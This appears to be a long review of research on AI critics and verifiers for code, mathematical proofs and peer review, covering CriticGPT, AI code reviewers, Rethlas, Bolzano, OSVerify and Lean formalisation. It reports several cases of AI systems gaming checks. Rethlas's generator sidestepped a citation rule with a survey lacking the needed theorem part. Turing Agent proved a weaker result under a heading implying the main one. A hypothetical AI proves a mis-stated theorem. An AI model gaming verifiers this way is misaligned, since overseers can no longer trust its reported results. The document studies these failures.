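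3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. Each critique gets scores from 1 to 7 for such things as whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses anything serious, whether it invents problems and how good it is overall.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then use reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

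A contractor who planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique found it. When there was no known bug, contractors agreed less about which critique was better. They may also have struggled to verify obscure claims or to notice what a critique had missed. In an automated evaluation, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. But planted bugs were more severe on average than the ones models make, and harder for people to find. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT also tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

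The last step is a search that runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique. The researchers make the model begin by quoting a passage, generate four continuations and keep the two that the reward model scores highest. They then make it add another quotation and comment to each. Four rounds of this produce 28 candidates, and the winner is the one with the highest value of

reward + bonus × number of quoted passages

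Suppose a critique that quotes two passages has a reward of 1.0, and one that quotes five has a reward of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. Raising the bonus to 0.2 puts the longer one ahead, at 1.7 to 1.4. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, so researchers can adjust the bonus to choose a balance without retraining the model. In the standard setting, a critique quoted four passages on average.

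### What CriticGPT achieved

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals.

The contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to criticise, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes did not know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard. The researchers stress that better reviewers surely exist.

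Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Bugs in the code | Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | A model's critique or a contractor's | Over 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT's critique or a contractor's | 62.8% |
| Natural | CriticGPT's critique or ChatGPT's | 62.7% |
| Natural | A contractor's critique with CriticGPT's help or without it | 60.4% |

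The paper's abstract reports that contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are correct, because the two results, shown in the second and third rows, are almost identical.

The natural bugs were errors that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers, so people could find them without a model's help. This may explain why the models' lead was smaller. The percentages measure which critique contractors preferred, not how many bugs it found. The announcement's claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" is based on the last row of the table.

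In the human-machine teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which is what Tao wants experienced people to do with an unreliable red team.

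CriticGPT also found problems in answers to ordinary questions, most of which involved no code. It reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported a problem in half the answers, for example, the comparable figure would be 12%. Some of the second contractors may also have believed a false alarm.

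Critiques did not significantly help people in the experiment with the most objective measure of success. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running them, and the researchers used a set of tests to establish the right answer. The experiment used an early critic without the search. The researchers had also generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, but only one critique of each.

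McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT writes better code after training on ratings from contractors who used a model critic, because that would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

### Reviewers in everyday use

CriticGPT reviewed short programs that fit in a single file. Programmers usually work on much larger projects and propose changes through pull requests, which show the changed lines so that others can comment before the change is merged into the main code. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was not suitable for this setting. By October 2025, their successor to CriticGPT was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

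OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives instructions for building a similar reviewer. The prompt tells the model that another engineer proposed the change and directs it to focus on issues such as correctness, performance and security. Attributing the change to another engineer may help when the model is reviewing its own code, since Tsui found that models correct a user's errors more readily than their own.

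OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the writer and reviewer could share blind spots. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely. Of these comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. But when they gave it less computation, its ability to find known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

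### Independent tests of bug finding

Outside researchers have measured recall by checking whether a model finds the problems that human reviewers found. Their results range widely:

- *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. None found more than 31% of the issues that people had raised.
- Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent. Together, the four solved about 40% of the tasks.
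- *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested newer models and counted only bugs. Claude Opus 5's first five findings covered 71.9% of them, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier.

Models have clearly improved, but some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Human reviewers make many comments that are not about bugs, such as requests to follow a project's conventions, which a model may have no way to know.

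Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a critique leads to better code. They turned each human reviewer's comment into a test that fails on the original code. An agent reviewed the pull request, a separate coding agent revised the code using only that review, and then they reran the test. In one case, a function crashed when given a list containing only the number 1. Codex described the problem differently from the human reviewer, but its critique led to a fix that passed the test.

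Another case shows that this method can reject a reasonable critique, because the human comments it relies on are an imperfect standard. A programmer had limited some text to 200 characters, and a human reviewer asked for a type of field with no limit. Claude Code also flagged that 200 characters might be too few, but suggested matching a limit of 400 used elsewhere or documenting the restriction. The revised code failed because the test checked for the reviewer's preferred type of field. The reviewer had worried that three 60-character names would not fit, but in the code as printed they would, because the limit applies to each name separately.

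Human findings are also incomplete. *PROBE* (2026) found that frontier coding agents find different bugs than maintainers fix. A benchmark based on human findings gives a critic no credit for a real bug that people overlooked. It can also make people look better or worse at finding bugs than they are. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, people caught 50% of the bugs before merging only because the benchmark was designed to take half its bugs from before the merge and half from after.

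Results also seem to conflict on whether more context helps. In *SWE-PRBench*, all eight models did worse when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code, whereas OpenAI's reviewer did better with access to the whole project. This may be because OpenAI's reviewer could choose which files to open and could run the program, while the benchmark gave its models a fixed selection to read.

### How many comments do developers accept?

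Field studies report very different acceptance rates, partly because they define acceptance differently.

| Source | What counts as success | Rate for AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the discussion as resolved or reports a fix | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moves towards the exact code suggested | 16.6% |

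The loosest measure of whether a comment is useful is whether developers mark it as resolved. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found that 71% were marked as resolved. The share of useful comments is probably lower, because developers can mark a discussion as resolved just to clear it from the page. Comments that included replacement code were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complex ones were less likely. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, they most often said that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was intentional.

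In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used the strictest measure, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to it. Across 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

Developers adopted a smaller share of the AI agents' suggestions, but the agents made so many more that they contributed about as many adopted changes as people did. Developers adopted about 14,600 of the agents' 88,011 suggestions and about 14,500 of people's 25,673, leaving about 73,000 and 11,000 unadopted, respectively. Among suggestions that fixed defects, they adopted about 5,500 from agents and 330 from people. Human reviewers may often describe a defect without writing the replacement code, and this count would leave out those contributions.

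A suggestion can be a useful critique even if nobody adopts it. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that a person had replied to. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary. For another 24.0%, the developer made a different fix, so the agent had probably identified a real problem. The sample may not be typical, because more than 85% of the conversations that agents started got no reply.

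The agents also raised a narrower range of issues than human reviewers did. More than 95% of the agents' comments reported defects or proposed improvements to the code, whereas people sought to understand the code in 31% of their comments on human-written code. One reviewer, for example, asked why the author was removing a component. Such a question can reveal that the author solved the wrong problem, but it would count as a failure in a measure based on adopted code.

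### Do fewer bugs reach users?

An accepted comment prevents a bug only if the bug was real, the fix worked and nobody would have caught it otherwise. The best way to measure how many bugs the reviews prevent would be to give AI reviews to a random half of a company's pull requests and count the bugs that appear later in each half, but none of these studies did that.

The closest evidence comes from bugs that human reviewers let through and people discovered only after merging. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5's first five findings covered 64.2% of these bugs. If code authors acted on those findings as often as they act on comments from OpenAI's reviewer, AI review would have prevented about a third of the bugs. The true share could be higher, because authors may give serious bugs more attention than the average comment, or lower, if they stop reading after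 several false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need a bug fix later. They give no figures, and the models that write the code were improving over the same period, so the model reviewer may not account for the whole decline. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Software quality also includes ease of maintenance, where the evidence is slightly unfavourable to AI agents. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted suggestions from AI agents added 0.24 lines of code on average, compared with 0.09 for people's. The agents' suggestions also made the code slightly more complex, while people's made it slightly simpler. However, the complexity measure counts the different paths a program can take, so adding a necessary check for bad input raises it. The differences are small and do not show whether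 the agents' changes made the software worse.

### The burden on human reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had roughly done so, and the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

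The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied more and more on AI review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

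The number of pull requests that received careful review rose, although their share fell. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had 310. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. Both before and after, half of all pull requests received only an approval with no comment.

The obvious signs of poor quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The same results would be expected if the AI reviewers had caught the bugs that people no longer looked for, or if the earlier human reviews had not caught many bugs, and the study cannot distinguish these explanations.

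One of its results points the other way, since a typical developer's bug-fixing pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Their data also left out service failures and long-term maintenance problems.

With AI review in place, AI-authored pull requests still took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after the researchers adjusted for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its productivity gains an upper bound rather than an average.

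Other projects also get little human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing for the rest. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues examined, agents started 928 review conversations about agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. However, results from public projects depend heavily on which agents and projects a study includes. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies of the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about review effort for this reason.

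Near the end of He and colleagues' study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Bugs that the AI misses are then more serious, because no person looks at the code afterwards. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on plausible but incorrect changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The models accepted fewer of these changes when they put more effort into the review, but the false-success rate stayed between 45% and 78% for every model in an exploratory analysis of what the models might have seen in training. Ordinary changes are less likely to be wrong than these deliberately difficult ones, so a much smaller share of a company's approvals would be mistaken. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people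 no longer read.

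## Can model critics check proofs and other arguments?

A proof is harder to review than a program because mathematicians write most proofs in prose and formulas, which nobody can run to see whether a step fails. Tao's weakest-link argument implies that one false step can invalidate a whole proof. Klowden and Tao mention AI-generated proofs with mistakes as basic as asserting that all odd numbers are prime.

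Mathematicians rarely check every line of a long proof. Klowden and Tao say that experienced readers first judge it by its "smell", for example whether the author can say which step overcomes the main difficulty. This has been reasonably reliable because when people lack the skill to prove a theorem, their writing usually shows it. A language model learns to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so its bad proofs can read as well as its good ones. A model critic may also struggle to tell them apart, since it too has only the prose to judge by.

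The critic must also judge how serious a mistake is. A misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but Klowden and Tao point out that an author can often repair a local error if the proof has a clear strategy. A critic that rejects every imperfect proof would reject many true theorems whose proofs could be repaired.

### Two ways to use a model verifier

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system that imitates an author and a referee using two agents, each a language model with tools and standing instructions.

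1. The generation agent tries examples and counterexamples, searches a database of about 13.6 million mathematical statements, and writes a candidate proof. It keeps its context between attempts, so it remembers which approaches failed.
2. A verification agent with a fresh context receives the proof and its references, but no record of how the generator arrived at them. It checks the individual steps and looks up the cited theorems. If the proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, it considers whether the assumption is unnecessary or the author has skipped a step.
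3. The verifier reports critical errors, gaps and possible repairs, and the generator revises the proof.

Rethlas's loop ends when a verifier finds no critical errors or gaps, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* by Liu (2026), who helped build the system. In one case, Rethlas took about 45 minutes to answer an algebra question that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. It abandoned two plans, found a little-known theorem that suggested a third, and used it to build a counterexample.

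In *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), several provers work in parallel on the same problem without seeing one another's current attempts. A single verifier then reads all their responses, criticises them and decides what to keep. Only the verifier can update the three documents that everyone reads in the next round, which hold notes, detailed proofs and the current result. Bolzano stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has solved the problem. In the reported experiments, its agents had no web search or other tools, so the verifier could not look up a cited theorem.

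In Bolzano, a wrongly accepted lemma can enter the shared documents, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that later agents may repeat it with increasing confidence. In Rethlas, each new verifier rereads the whole proof, so it may catch an error that an earlier one missed. But the loop also gives the generator many chances to get a bad proof accepted. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs and its mistakes are independent, a generator that submits ten flawed proofs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

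The fresh context may not make the verifier very independent. Both of Rethlas's agents normally use GPT-5.4, and Song's tests showed no clear benefit from a fresh session. Rethlas and Bolzano rely on general-purpose models with instructions, whereas some developers train a model specifically to find faults in proofs, as with DeepSeekMath-V2.

Larger systems are more sensitive to false acceptances. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, builds a graph of small facts that a verifier has accepted and that several agents reuse. Its final proof of one theorem needed 499 of these facts. If one accepted fact in 1,000 were wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 were right would be about 61%. Liu reports that the Danus verifier occasionally accepts false claims, but the graph makes false claims easier to remove, because revoking a fact also removes everything that depends on it.

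Google's Aletheia divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, whereas Rethlas returns the criticism to the agent that wrote the proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Aletheia also uses Google Search to check theorems and avoid invented references. According to Liu, Aletheia solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' current research, a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions. These counts of successes don't show how many other proofs passed Aletheia's verifier but didn't satisfy the experts.

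*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that pursues several lines of investigation in parallel and requires cycles of review. The research organisation Epoch AI tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, without showing the problems to the system's developers. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19%. The paper credits the parallel work, the reviews and the tools together, so the separate contribution of the reviews is unknown. Epoch AI marked only the final answers, and a correct answer can follow from a faulty argument, as in Bilal and colleagues' geometry example.

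### How often are accepted proofs wrong?

The published results for Rethlas show that it can produce correct proofs, but not how often its verifier accepts incorrect ones. Measuring that rate would require an independent check of every proof the verifier accepts. Ju and colleagues present case studies, and *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents solutions that human experts verified.

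Individual cases from Rethlas show both strict checking and a lapse. Liu describes a problem on which its verifier accepted none of three attempts. On another problem, Rethlas produced a correct argument with a faulty citation. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full every theorem it cites. The generator avoided quoting the book by citing a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem did not include the part the proof needed.

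Zámečník and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate. They ran Bolzano on about 3,800 open problems that models had extracted from research papers. People then assessed the results that Bolzano flagged as promising.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 (36%) |
| Earlier computer science conferences | 900 | 57 | about 40 (70%) |
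| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | about 80 (58%) |
| STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference | 420 | 41 | 4 confirmed |

In the first three rows, just under half of the promising results solved the problem. Some of the others solved a weaker version of the question or rediscovered a known result, so not all of them were false proofs. The counts of solved problems are estimates based partly on language models' judgements, although feedback from the papers' authors suggests that the estimates are reasonable.

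Zámečník and colleagues selected four of the 41 promising STOC results to send to the authors and report only those, so the other 37 did not necessarily fail. The authors confirmed all four, but in two cases they reviewed only the main idea. Nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that Bolzano did not flag, so the number of correct proofs it missed is unknown.

The error rate in papers that developers consider finished depends on what counts as an error. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used their proof-checking system, OSVerify, to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, which OpenAI's internal models had missed and human experts then confirmed. But the main conclusions of all 11 papers survived revision, which is what matters most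 to someone who wants to use the theorems.

Repeated reviews can miss the same error. An early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, passed 12 rounds of review by models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft. If each review independently had a 30% chance of finding the error, all 12 would miss it only about 1.4% of the time. The error may have been very hard to spot, but the reviewers may also tend to miss the same kinds of error, as Goel and colleagues' work on similar mistakes across models would suggest.

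Liu gives another example from an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in algebra. A first AI review missed a major error that OSVerify caught. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify caught another error that broke it. These examples come from people who helped build OSVerify and had reason to choose its successes. Confirmed mistakes also don't show how many false alarms the experts had to read.

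### What formal verification adds

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. The difficulty is translating the proof into Lean's language, which Klowden and Tao estimate takes people five to ten times as long as writing the original.

Ju and colleagues automated this work with a second system, Archon, which translated Rethlas's answer to Anderson's question into about 19,000 lines of Lean code. This took roughly 80 hours, with no mathematical help from people. The researchers estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same work would have taken an expert several months.

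Archon had to fill gaps that Rethlas's verifier had let pass. Ju and colleagues call some of these gaps non-trivial, but say a human mathematician would consider some of the missing details negligible. A model's verdict of "zero gaps" therefore reflects a much looser standard than Lean's. Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person must still check that the formal theorem and its definitions mean what the mathematician intended.

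A valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2, assuming that natural numbers start at 1. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI that allows zero and then produces a valid formal proof that the theorem is false, for example by using 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the proof because it establishes the statement Lean was given.

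Translation errors are common in practice. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates theorems and proofs into Lean. One agent translates the theorem and compares the result with the original wording, and other agents then build the proof. The researchers tested the first agent on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science.

| Model inside Turing Agent | Lean accepts the statement's form | A reviewer also finds it faithful |
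|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |

According to the reviewer, around 40% of the statements that Lean accepted therefore differed in meaning from the original. Claude Code, the best of the other systems tested, produced faithful statements about 41% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 29% with DeepSeek. The reviewer was a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so these rates depend on the kind of judgement that formal verification is supposed to replace.

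Proving a statement that someone else had already formalised was easier. Turing Agent proved about 83% of 248 such theorems with either model, while Claude Code with DeepSeek proved slightly more, 86.7%. The test used an easy mode that supplied helpful lemmas from the surrounding project.

A formal proof also doesn't necessarily confirm the original argument. Chen and colleagues observed that their agents sometimes chose a different mathematical construction because it made the next steps easier. If the new proof works, the theorem is true, but the published proof could still contain a mistake. Turing Agent therefore has another model compare the finished Lean proof with the original and flag any argument that was replaced.

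OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts show how uneven formal coverage can be. An internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced the 722 manuscripts, which the company released in 372 families of results. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, since few people can have read many of the manuscripts closely by then.

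Coverage was better in theoretical computer science, where Lean had fully verified 99 of 121 problems. Chen and colleagues used Turing Agent on the remaining 22 and present three as completed. Two of these are new bounds. The one on random hypergraphs needed 27 auxiliary claims, and the one on random logic puzzles needed 108.

The third is a real case of the problem Klowden and Tao describe. The manuscript's main result concerns number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives zero. Turing Agent instead proved the corresponding result for characteristic zero, which covers systems such as the rational numbers, and took the central step from a theorem that OpenAI had already formalised. Chen and colleagues say this in their description of the case. But a reader who saw only the heading, which contains the phrase "every positive characteristic", and the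 report of a successful Lean check would think the manuscript's main result had been verified.

A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and according to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Reading the definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof, but it takes expertise, and the definitions may be subtle for a result like this.

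Some evaluations now avoid using models to judge proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each and had every solution formally verified. This makes its count of solved problems much more trustworthy than Bolzano's estimates. However, according to the paper, the effect on mathematics will depend on whether human experts understand the solutions, which a formal check does not guarantee.

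### Critics before a judge

Most arguments have no formal version. Klowden and Tao point out that even in mathematics, only part of the reasoning is deductive, and the rest includes evidence for a conjecture and reasons to expect a method to work elsewhere. For such arguments, one option is to have a critic make specific accusations and a separate judge decide whether each is true.

OSVerify checks proofs with an error proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole proof, then divides it into two parts and divides each part again, examining up to seven overlapping pieces. It has access to the full proof throughout and lists every possible error it finds. The validator then takes these one at a time and classifies each as substantial, minor or not a real error.

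The validator judges each alleged error 16 times. If it judges one error substantial 3 times and another 13 times, the proof's score is the higher share, 13/16, because a single serious error is enough to invalidate a proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Nie and colleagues argue that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a verifier should reject very few of them. They therefore measured how many wrong proofs each method accepted when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. They used weak models to simulate the case where a problem is too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b on proofs from the Putnam competition, on Hard2Verify (a set of model-written solutions that experts have marked) and on First Proof.

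| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |

Asking the model for a single verdict was not usable on Putnam or First Proof because the model rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs. Judging a specific accusation seems easier than judging a whole proof. In Nie and colleagues' tests on First Proof, the model scored 0.68 at separating good from bad proofs and 0.90 at separating good from bad accusations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same amount of computation, so its advantage does not come only from making more calls to the model.

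Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct. At the Putnam rates, an expert would read about 13 proofs for every correct one after filtering by voting, 7 after OSVerify and 3 after the trained version. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs on which they report the main results, and the sets contain only 35 to 50 correct proofs each. On the research problems, even the best version let through more than a third of the wrong proofs.

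The results also suggest that the critic misled the validator. When Nie and colleagues required that no correct Putnam proof be lost, the untrained system could not reject any wrong ones. Given how the score works, this implies that at least one correct proof received a false accusation that the validator upheld in all 16 votes. No threshold can separate that proof from a wrong one, and more votes are unlikely to help if the validator finds the same false argument convincing every time. Training the validator largely solved the problem on this set, as it then rejected 86% of the wrong proofs without losing a correct one.

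Nie and colleagues also tested debate between models as a way to check the Hard2Verify proofs. They again used gpt-oss-120b, and no correct proofs were lost.

| Method | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|
| Votes on the whole proof | 60.9% |
| Votes after a debate | 71.2% |
| Debate to find errors, then a validator | 80.8% |
| OSVerify's own proposer, then a validator | 83.2% |

Debate rejected about 10 percentage points more of the wrong proofs than ordinary voting, although it may have used more computation. Adding a judge for each accusation raised the rejection rate by about another 10 points. With that judge in place, debate did no better than a single critic that reads the proof in pieces.

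In these experiments the critics and the judge were copies of one model, and the researchers already knew which proofs were correct. People who judge ordinary arguments usually don't know beforehand which ones are correct. Contractors in Saunders and colleagues' study reported more faults when they saw a model's critiques, but some of that increase may come from persuasion rather than better judgement. In McAleese and colleagues' study, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program.

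Scores from a model judge with no answer key are even weaker evidence. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes papers in applied mathematics and checks its own derivations before a person sees them. Gemini-3-Pro consistently gave its papers perfect scores. Those scores can help compare systems that write papers, but a proof with a well-hidden gap could get the same score.

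## Does model feedback improve papers, reviews and other writing?

Studies of feedback on writing rely heavily on people's opinions, which a plausible but wrong critique can sway. Researchers at OpenAI faced this problem in 2022 when they tested whether a model's critiques help people review summaries.

### Planting flaws in summaries

In that experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list every fault they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click and then edit the wording. There were three kinds of summary: one by the model, one by a contractor doing an honest job, and one in which the same contractor tried to hide a flaw. Contractors reviewed each kind with and without the critiques, which made six conditions.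 A different contractor worked in each condition, so nobody reviewed the same passage twice.

Contractors assisted by model critiques reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They rated the model's summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 from contractors without help. Most of the extra critiques were minor, but they also reported more major and critical faults.

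These results alone don't show that reviewing improved, because a contractor who accepted every suggestion would also report more faults and give lower ratings, even if many of the suggestions were wrong. The hidden flaws allowed a stricter test. The person who planted each flaw checked whether the reviewers had found it and judged whether each of their critiques was valid.

| In the misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
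|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques that were also novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is good evidence that the contractors reviewed better, because accepting bad critiques can't help anyone find a planted flaw. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in novel critiques is small enough to be due to chance.

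The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so help doesn't seem to have made the contractors much less careful. But they wrote more critiques, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than those who worked alone. Even with help, the contractors reviewing summaries missed more than half of the planted flaws. Nobody revised the summaries afterwards, so the experiment shows that critiques can improve a review but doesn't test whether they improve the work being reviewed.

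### Feedback for peer reviewers

In peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before publication, and authors often complain that the reviews are short and vague. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which a model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews.

The system prompts reviewers to add detail to vague comments, identifies parts of the paper that may answer their questions, and suggests rewording unprofessional remarks. It does not propose new criticisms of the paper. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft the feedback, a third merges the drafts, a fourth acts as a critic and removes anything inaccurate or trivial, and a fifth formats the result. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system identified results already in the paper for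 a version of Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system classified 2,692 of these as needing none, and its feedback on another 829 failed automatic quality tests, so 18,946 reviewers received comments. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and the papers' authors never saw them.

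Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews selected for feedback that got none, most of which were already well written. With those included, at least 22.4% of the selected reviews changed, still more than twice the control group's rate.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is one of the few blind human comparisons in research on model feedback, but the sample favoured the feedback because it included only reviews whose writers had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. Reviews revised after feedback also grew by an average of 80 words, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length easily biases people who rate reviews. The comparison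 did not include reviews that the control group had revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The feedback had a small effect on the rest of the process. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were 6% longer, and those reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better reviews could still lead a conference to accept different papers without changing its acceptance rate. To detect that, researchers would need an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

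### Reviews written by AI

AAAI, another AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and gave all 22,977 papers in full review a review written by an AI system. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AI review contained no score and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Each paper cost less than $1 to review.

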